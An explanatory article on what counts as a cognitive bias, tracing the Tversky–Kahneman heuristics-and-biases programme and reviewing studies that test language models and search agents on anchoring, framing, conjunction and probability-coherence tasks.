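# What counts as a cognitive bias in a machine: the heuristics-and-biases programme applied to artificial agents

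## What is a bias in the heuristics-and-biases programme?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a norm of rationality, a standard by which a judgement or choice counts as correct. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way and do not cancel out over many people or trials. Psychologists call errors with no consistent direction "noise". The concept of cognitive bias took its present shape in the heuristics-and-biases programme, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. Since about 2022 researchers have put the programme's test questions to language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of text, and the models have often answered as people do. Whether those answers mean the same thing in a machine as in a person depends partly on what the psychologists were claiming about people.

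### The two norms

Tversky and Kahneman measured judgements of likelihood against probability theory, and choices against expected utility theory.

Probability theory asks for less than one might expect. Outside dice, cards and random samples it does not fix the right probability of anything. Two people who know different things may give the same event different probabilities without either being wrong, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, pointed out. What the theory constrains is how one person's probabilities fit together. The simplest constraint is the conjunction rule:

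P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Whenever A holds, B either holds too or does not, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Because the last term cannot be negative, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). This rule holds for any A and B, related or not, whatever the evidence. Probabilities that satisfy all such constraints are coherent.

Coherent judgments can still be biased, though. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, imagined a gambler who thinks tails is more likely after every run of heads. The gambler's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still contradict the gambler's own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Comparing judgments with the facts can also reveal errors. In most of the studies that the article reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained some quantity, but the true value fell outside about 30 percent of the time.

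Expected utility theory deals with choice. If an option leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u(x) is the value the chooser puts on outcome x, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a rational chooser takes the option with the highest total. The function u belongs to the chooser, so the theory leaves a lot of room for taste. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, gave the example of an 85 percent chance of $1,000 against $800 for certain. The gamble is worth $850 on average, yet most people take the $800. That is no mistake: $800 may well be worth more to them than 85 percent of what $1,000 is worth.

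The formula contains only probabilities and outcomes, so describing the same options differently should not change the choice. This requirement is called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked the main assumptions behind the formula by how hard they are to give up. The weakest, which many theorists had already dropped, was that a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which all the options have the same outcome. Invariance ranked highest, as an assumption so basic that theorists tend to make it without listing it as an axiom.

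### Errors as evidence for a hidden procedure

A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or choosing that ignores some of the relevant information. Heuristics can't be observed directly, and a good one usually gives the same right answer as careful calculation, so a right answer rarely shows which one a person used. Tversky and Kahneman therefore looked for cases where the two give different answers. The subtitle of their 1974 article summarises the method: "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty."

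Tversky and Kahneman modelled their account of bias on an effect in vision. People use an object's sharpness as a cue to its distance, and the cue is fairly good within any one scene because farther objects look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days. Someone who knew nothing about the visual system could infer the cue from this pattern of errors.

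Tversky and Kahneman argued about probability in the same way. Suppose people judge how likely a man is to be an engineer by how closely he resembles the stereotype of one, a method the two called the representativeness heuristic. His resemblance to the stereotype does not depend on how many engineers there are, so we would expect people who judge this way to ignore that number. In the experiment, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that it held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times higher where engineers were the majority, but both sets of participants gave practically the same probabilities.

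Without any sketch, participants correctly answered 70 or 30 percent. With a sketch that carried no information either way, they answered 50 percent whatever the mix. They could use the proportions but ignored them once they had a person to compare with a stereotype, so plain ignorance of statistics would not explain both results.

The article described two more heuristics. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who heard a list of men's and women's names thought it held more names of whichever sex had the more famous people on it. Adjustment from an anchor means starting from a number at hand and moving too little away from it. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was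 25 for the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 for the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce this anchoring effect.

Many different procedures can lead to the same answer, so an error alone does not show that a particular heuristic produced it. The philosophical paper *Cognitive bias in large language models* explains that the errors could still support the inference to heuristics because they were specific and nobody expected them on other grounds. An error is evidence for a heuristic to the extent that the heuristic predicts it and rival explanations do not.

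### The Linda problem

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old philosophy graduate who, as a student, cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. They wrote the description to fit an active feminist but not a bank teller. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Eighty-five percent chose the second.

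Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the answer breaks the conjunction rule. If there is a 5 percent chance that Linda is a teller, and a 90 percent chance that a teller with her past is a feminist, the chance that she is both is 4.5 percent. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

The 85 percent shows that people made an error, but not that they used a heuristic. The evidence for a heuristic came from a separate comparison, in which one group of students ranked eight descriptions of Linda's present life by how well she resembled the typical member of each class, and another group ranked them by probability. The average ranks of the two groups correlated at 0.98. Students asked about probability had therefore given almost exactly the ranking that others gave for similarity, and there is nothing wrong with it as a ranking of similarity.

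Much of the rest of the paper describes attempts to eliminate the fallacy. Students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". That reading makes less sense when people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the scale and then made several other changes.

| Version of the question | Respondents | Share breaking the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
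| Pick the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller" expanded to "whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick the statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

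Statistical training helped in the last of these versions, where the two statements appeared side by side. It made almost no difference when they appeared in a list of eight, where 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, compared with 89 percent of students with no statistics. Some conditions therefore weaken the fallacy while others don't affect it, and a comparison with a machine can take all of them into account.

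### The disease problem

The standard test of invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They told students that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the same options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose D.

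C is A in other words, and D is B. Expected utility theory does not say which programme is right. Write u(s) for the value of s survivors. The sure programme is better if

u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0)

and the gamble is better if the inequality runs the other way. Either is a permissible set of values. But the same inequality governs both versions of the question, so apart from the luck of who landed in which group, the share choosing the sure programme should have been the same. It fell from 72 percent to 22. A change of choice when the same options come in different words is a framing effect.

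Kahneman and Tversky explained this by how people value outcomes, not by any of the three heuristics of 1974. In their account, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to play safe when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, so 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" sets it at nobody dead, so 400 deaths are a loss.

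Each student saw only one version, so no student contradicted himself. But according to Kahneman and Tversky, the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Their conflicting answers puzzled them. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to take the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and to gamble when they were described as lives lost. They also wanted to give the same answer both times, so they accepted the norm of consistency that they were breaking.

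That acceptance is part of the definition. Kahneman (2002) conceded in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* that there is no general test of whether two decision problems are "the same", so he and Tversky spoke of framing effects only where the choosers themselves, on reflection, regarded the two problems as effectively identical. Researchers can easily check this with students by showing them both problems and asking. It is much less clear what would count as a language model's considered view.

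### How bias came loose from heuristics

The 1974 article never defined a heuristic. Kahneman acknowledged this in 2002 and gave a definition he had since developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick: a person judges by a heuristic when, asked about one attribute, they assess another that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone asked to estimate a probability might estimate a resemblance instead. Anchoring is not a heuristic by this definition, because the anchor brings to mind a value of the right quantity rather than substituting a different quantity. The anchoring effect is still a bias, but psychologists continue to disagree about what produces it.

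As the programme grew, researchers across the field increasingly studied biases for their own sake, apart from heuristics, a separation that *Cognitive bias in large language models* calls a divorce. The same paper collects the resulting definitions, including two that describe biases without mentioning a procedure. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dale Griffin define biases as departures from normative rational theory. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, writing about language models in 2022, defined them as "systematic patterns of deviation from rational judgment".

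The evidence needed to call a machine biased therefore depends on which sense of the word is meant. In the 1974 sense, the claim includes a hypothesis about how the machine arrives at its answers. The later sense describes only the answers, so a table of percentages can establish the bias. Researchers can easily show a bias in the later sense and then write as if they had shown one in the 1974 sense. Both senses also assume that the answers are being judged against the right norm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed this, as have defenders of resource rationality, the standard of making the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

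### Other things called bias

People who work on machine learning use "bias" in three other senses, and one system can be biased in all of them at once.

Statistical bias is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy on average has a bias of two kilos. Statistical bias is not necessarily a fault. An estimator's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance (how much it varies from sample to sample), so accepting a little bias can make estimates more accurate overall. Statistical bias also requires a true value for comparison, which the Linda problem lacks. The students' error was in the relation between two probabilities, regardless of Linda's actual job. People can also be anchored and still be accurate. If the wheel of fortune happened to stop at the correct percentage, it would pull their estimates towards the truth.

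Inductive bias is what a learner assumes beyond its data. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit "add two each time" and infinitely many other rules, so a learner that predicts 8 next must already have preferred some rules to others. Without such a preference, it could not generalise.

Most research on bias in language models has been about social bias, which is unfair treatment or portrayal of people based on the group they belong to. Social bias is relevant to the Linda problem, because the students were judging by a stereotype. But the conjunction fallacy would be a fallacy even if the stereotype were fair, and a model that treated every group alike could still commit it.

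### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of mostly human-written text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. They minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. These are probabilities of tokens, not of the events that the tokens describe, so they can add up to exactly one even when the network writes that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. If people in the training text mostly make that claim, a network that predicts the text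 well will reproduce it.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. They usually then collect comparisons between answers and train the model towards the kind people prefer. Since 2024 the leading developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes out its working on a problem, for example in mathematics or programming, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the sequences that ended in a correct answer more likely. These later stages are all called fine-tuning, and they can remove an error left by pretraining or introduce a new one.

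None of these targets is itself the conjunction rule or invariance. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey of the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue more generally that language models look irrational because people score them on something other than what their training aimed at, not because they fall short of that aim. This is a fair warning against treating every wrong answer as a malfunction, but the answer is still wrong.

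To produce text, software draws the next token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the network gives token i the raw score zᵢ, the chance of drawing it is

exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature makes the software draw the most probable tokens more often. At zero it always takes the top token, but small rounding differences between runs can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. A different early token can change everything after it, including the working. The same unchanged model can therefore answer "bank teller" now and "feminist bank teller" a minute later.

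Researchers deal with this by asking a model the same question many times and reporting the percentage of runs in which it commits the fallacy. If 85 percent of 142 students commit the fallacy, most of those individuals made the error. The same percentage across 142 runs of one model instead estimates how likely that model is to give the fallacious answer.

### Four ways to have the same bias

If a language model picks the feminist bank teller most of the time, the conclusion that it has the same bias as the students could mean four things.

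The claim may be that the model's answers break the same norm as the students' answers did. A batch of answers can establish this, provided that the norm applies to the model and that the model was answering the same question as the students.

A claim that a model has a human bias may be about the pattern of errors, meaning the conditions under which they appear, grow and fade. One test is whether an offer to bet lowers the model's error rate, as it did the students'. A model can violate the same norm as the students without showing the same pattern. If it gambled when the options mentioned lives saved and played safe when they mentioned deaths, it would violate invariance as the students did, but in the opposite direction.

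The claim may instead be about where the tendency came from. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people routinely assess similarity as part of perceiving events and understanding messages, so a similarity judgment is already available when they face a question about probability. A model may instead have learned the error directly from text by people who made it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi take this view of systems that learn statistically from human data, and contrast them with rule-based programs, where the bias enters through the rules that people wrote. Evidence about origin has to come from the training, specifically from what was in the text and at which stage the error appeared.

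Finally, there is the process that leads from the question to the answer. For the students, the claim is that they substituted an impression of similarity for a judgement of probability. For a model, it would be that something in the network makes a corresponding substitution. The 1974 method is to infer the process from the pattern of errors. This is riskier with a machine that has learned from human answers, because it could reproduce human errors without the process that caused them, just as a pupil who copies a neighbour's arithmetic test reproduces the mistakes without making the slips behind them.

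## How do machines answer the tests that show bias in people?

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions of the disease problem to separate groups of students. A single language model can take the place of both groups by answering each version in a separate conversation. In these experiments, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless the researcher copies it into the new prompt.

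### How a bias test works

A typical test is a pair of prompts. The control prompt describes a decision and lists some options. The treatment prompt is the same except for one added element that would induce the bias in people.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote such pairs for 30 biases. In one of their anchoring items, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget to promote a new service on social media. In the control prompt, the manager chooses one of eleven levels, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In the treatment prompt, the manager must first say whether the allocation will be more than 87 percent. A program supplied the number 87, so it is unrelated to what the promotion needs.

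The two answers are then turned into a bias score by this formula:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the control answer, a₂ is the treatment answer, and y₁ and y₂ are reference values that depend on the bias. The tester sets k to +1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually err. Suppose the model chooses 50 percent in the control and 70 percent in the treatment, and the reference value for both is the anchor, 87. The answers are 37 and 17 points from the anchor, so with k = +1 the score is (37 − 17)/37, or about 0.54. A score of zero would mean that the two answers were equally far from the anchor, and a negative score would mean that the treatment answer was farther from it.

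For most of the biases they tested, Malberg and colleagues used a simpler formula, subtracting the treatment answer from the control answer and dividing by the larger of the two. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reused some of their items but divided the shift by the length of the scale, so a move from the sixth to the eighth of eleven options scores 2/10, or 0.2. The same pair of answers can score 0.54 or 0.2 depending on the formula, and scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

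Computing these scores doesn't require knowing the right budget because, as with the disease problem, the evidence of bias is that the answer changed when only an irrelevant detail was changed.

### Early results

Many of the first studies used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated the model as a participant in a psychology experiment. It made several human-like errors but often did as well as people or better. However, small changes in wording could make it perform much worse. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 showed several effects found in people, such as priming, but not anchoring.

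Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave language models questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some came from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger models increasingly gave the tempting answer, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided it. The intuitive error was therefore a sign of partial competence, because a model that cannot make sense of the question has no particular reason to answer "ten cents".

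In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found a less tidy pattern than the shift from human-like errors to correct answers that these results might suggest. They gave seven models twelve tasks, including the Linda problem, ten times each. They recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was human-like. A wrong answer counted as human-like if it was the error people typically make.

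GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 29 percent. In all seven models, most wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the typical human error in 22 percent of its answers and some other error in 44 percent. One of Meta's Llama 2 models, given a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that switching made no difference. People also get this puzzle wrong, but rarely in this way. Models also gave different answers when asked the same question again, so some of the apparent bias in studies that collected only one answer per question may have been chance.

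### Two large surveys

The early studies used a handful of famous problems. To create many more, Malberg and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in the details of their templates for 200 management scenarios. They produced five versions for each of the 30 biases in each scenario, or 30,000 pairs of prompts in total. A manual check of 300 pairs found three with flaws that could affect the test. They ran 20 models at temperature zero and reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

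Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and most of the average scores were in the human direction. The average was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, where individual models ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. The clearest exceptions were status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, investors' habit of selling winners too early and holding on to losers. On both tests the models tended towards change.

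As a check, Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random. Its scores averaged about zero because the positive and negative ones cancelled out. If we ignore the signs, the random program looks more biased than any of the real models, with an average of 0.54 against their 0.36, so a large unsigned score can come from noise alone.

For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates covering eight biases, and filled each one in 25 ways. They wrote every scenario at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts, and ran them on 45 models, 20 of them at several temperatures. This produced nearly 2.9 million responses. They marked certain answers to each question as biased and counted how often a model gave one, without a control prompt for comparison. The share of biased answers ranged from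 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Alibaba's smallest model, which has half a billion parameters.

Extra detail in the prompt usually reduced bias. In tests of availability bias, it cut the share of biased answers from 28 to 13 percent. But in tests of overattribution, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances, the share rose from 33 to as much as 48 percent.

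The two surveys disagree about whether larger models are less biased. Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and bias, while Knipper and colleagues found that bias generally fell as models grew, up to about 32 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured bias. Both tested the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Malberg and colleagues found it among the least biased models, though it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests. Knipper and colleagues found it the second most biased of 45. Erratic answers tend to cancel out in a signed score, but an erratic model choosing among only a few options will often pick the "biased" one by chance. Larger models may therefore have scored better in Knipper and colleagues' survey partly because they answered less erratically.

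Their count also depends on which answers they marked as biased, and some of those choices are doubtful. To illustrate representativeness, they describe an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and boots and the other in a shirt and dress trousers. They count it as biased to guess that the one in the shirt is the therapist. But electricians wear overalls to work far more often than therapists do, so Bayes' rule supports the guess. In the engineer problem, the error was ignoring the proportions in the group, not using the description. The models did worst on representativeness, and items like this one may help explain why.

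### Preferences and beliefs

An average over many biases can hide opposite trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) separated questions about preferences, which they judged by expected utility theory, from questions about beliefs, which they judged by probability theory. They gave both kinds to twelve models, three from each of four companies: an older model, a large newer one and a small newer one.

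One preference question from Kahneman and Tversky has two parts. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble gives you an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first part and the gamble in the second, which violates invariance.

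On the six preference questions, newer and larger models gave more of the human answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave one, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku gave three, and the large Claude 3 Opus gave four. On the ten belief questions, newer and larger models gave fewer of the human answers and more correct ones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

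To explain the two trends, Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models may have more of the statistical knowledge that belief questions need, and that training on human feedback may push models towards human preferences. But there were only six preference questions, so the rise within the Claude family depends on three answers.

Knipper and colleagues' results do not fit the preference trend well. The larger models they tested were less affected by framing than the smaller ones, and o4-mini gave the biased answer only 6 percent of the time. This may depend on the kind of question. One of their framing examples offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 11 percent mortality is 89 percent success. A choice about whether to gamble with $1,500 can't be settled by calculation in the same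 way. Models may have improved mainly on questions whose answer can be worked out, whether those questions are labelled as being about beliefs or preferences.

Neither of the large surveys compared its models with people answering the same items, so they cannot show whose biases are stronger. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) did make that comparison. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to favour doing nothing over acting, than the human participants did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite course of action tended to flip these models' advice, but not people's.

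### Newer models and newer questions

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, repeated some of the well-known tests of bias on recent commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. However, new questions are a better test, because the well-known problems and their solutions are widely available online and the models may simply have learned the answers.

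Avena and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 probability problems on which intuition tends to mislead, and took 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96 percent on the textbook exercises and 59 percent on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best, at 84 percent. Performance was on average more than 20 percent lower on disguised versions of famous paradoxes than on the originals.

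One of the disguised problems is based on the Monty Hall problem, the game-show puzzle that Llama 2 got wrong. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three.

In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and you want the valuable sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. You see the ordinary sheep. If you had picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show you the ordinary one. If you had picked the car, the host had two sheep to choose from and would have shown you the ordinary one only half the time. What you saw is therefore twice as likely if you already have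 the valuable sheep, so you should stay, which wins two times in three. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the original version.

That is a systematic error, but it differs from the usual human error on the original problem, which is to think that switching makes no difference. These problems were hard for the models of early 2026, but the 59 percent figure counts all wrong answers, not only the intuitive ones, so it doesn't measure how many of the failures were biases.

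Tests in other fields have also found bias on new items. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) tested GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on newly generated software-engineering dilemmas that contained biasing language. The models showed bias in 5.9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the bias, and in up to 49 percent of the more complex dilemmas.

Kraishan asked whether reasoning for longer removes such effects. He gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, covering six biases, to seven models released since late 2024, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaged ten answers to each prompt. All seven had positive anchoring scores, between 0.11 and 0.20. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than their counterparts that did not, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model. The amounts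 of reasoning were modest, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most about 620 tokens per answer, even when allowed to use thousands.

Kraishan also reports that every model showed the reverse of the human framing effect, with an average score of −0.34, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found +0.41. The difference in sign may come from the order of subtraction. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the reverse, apparently with the same values of k. In the framing items, the control prompt has the favourable wording. A model that gives higher ratings when the wording is favourable, as people do, would then score positive on Malberg and colleagues' formula and negative on Kraishan's. The order of subtraction doesn't affect the size of the shift, so the models' answers did depend on the wording, but the claim that they shifted in the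 opposite direction to people's is doubtful.

Of these studies, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested the most recent models. Xiao and Yu asked agents, which are models that can use tools, about invented people and events, so that no agent could know the answers from its training. Each agent had to search a small collection of documents, some of which supported a wrong answer.

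One experiment swapped the order of two search results, so that the document supporting the wrong answer came either before or after the one supporting the right answer. A second gave the agent a record of ten steps of fruitless work and measured how often it then changed its approach, compared with agents given an equally long but neutral record. In a third, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

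| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Fall in changes of approach after fruitless work | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | none detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | none detected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
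| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | none detected | 21.5 |

Xiao and Yu call this order effect "anchoring", although no number is involved. The agent may have been using order partly to break ties. The first page of results had one document on each side, and the agent could make only three tool calls, so it often had no good reason to prefer either answer. When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence at once (in their worked example, three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one), order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten models they tested.

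Both GPT-5.6 models found evidence for the right answer much less often after a wrong suggestion. This could be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but it could also be trust in the user or poorly chosen search terms. An agent that has been given a name tends to search for it, and a keyword search returns documents that mention that name.

### From the same direction to the same pattern

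The surveys mostly show that a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's would. To have the same pattern of errors, the model's shift must also grow and shrink under the same conditions. Xiao and Yu tested one such condition in their experiment with fruitless work. They modelled it on the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. A record of fruitless work made eight of the nine models tested less likely to change approach, though all but Qwen3-Next still usually did. In the human research, personal responsibility for the original decision is an important condition, so Xiao and Yu described the same failed steps to some agents as their own work and to others as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference between the two groups in any model.

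Few studies of models vary the conditions in this way. Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) add in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* that tests of models often borrow one particular kind of experiment from psychology, and that the kind of experiment affects how well people do. So a match between people and models on one kind of experiment may not extend to others.

Even if a model's answers matched people's under every condition, the shared pattern would not show where the model's behaviour came from or what process produced it. *CogBias* (2026), another set of bias tests for models, accordingly uses "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles a human bias and makes no claim about the process behind it.

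## Which of these errors are systematic, and which are noise or artefacts of the test?

A model's wrong answer may come from a bias, from more or less random variation, or from a feature of the test unrelated to the bias under study. Researchers can't tell which from a single answer. They have to ask for the same judgement several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, and see which errors remain.

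### Two routes to one probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven current models and one rule, the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z is true, then

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one test item, X is the closure of a textile plant. Several news sources, some careful and some careless, have reported on whether it will close. The records in the prompt imply a 25.8 percent chance that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4 percent chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4 percent chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 31 percent.

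Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Zhu and Griffiths had already shown that language models break simpler rules about events described in the prompt. In Potash's test, the models also had to infer something the prompt left unstated, such as whether a source was careful.

Potash then compared the model's direct answer, P(X), with D, the total that its other answers imply. The difference between the two, in log-odds, is the residual:

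r = ln[P(X) / (1 − P(X))] − ln[D / (1 − D)]

Suppose a model directly gives X a probability of 0.60. In the other calls, it gives z a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.3, and puts X at 0.8 if z is true and 0.2 if z is false. Then D = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The log-odds of 0.60 are 0.41 and those of 0.62 are 0.49, so the residual is about −0.08. The minus sign means the direct answer is lower than the other answers imply. On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 percent is as large as a move from 33 to 50 percent.

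Both 0.60 and 0.62 could be far from the truth. The residual measures only coherence.

### Splitting the residual

A residual of −0.08 on one item could easily be due to chance. Potash therefore asked some of the items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If an item's residuals are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, the model is unstable but has no consistent error. If they are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, there is an error that rewording does not remove.

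To separate the two over many items, Potash treated each residual as a fixed error for that item plus random scatter. The rewording noise, σ, comes from the scatter:

σ² = the average, over items, of the variance of the three residuals

The persistent residual comes from what is left after averaging the three wordings:

persistent² = the average, over items, of (mean residual)² − σ²/3

The subtraction is needed because the mean of three noisy numbers is rarely exactly zero, even when the model has no fixed error. Since each wording was tested only once, σ also includes ordinary variation between runs.

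Some of the persistent part may be a lean, an average error that all the items share. The rest is spread, which is how much the fixed errors vary from item to item. The two combine as persistent² = lean² + spread².

| Model | Mean residual, ignoring sign | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | −0.01 |
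| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | +0.14 |

The first column covers all the items, while the others cover only those asked in three wordings, so comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed from the implied ones by less than two percentage points on average.

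GLM and Gemini have identical mean residuals, so asking each question only once would have made them look equally incoherent. But most of GLM's incoherence was instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini more often made the same error under every wording.

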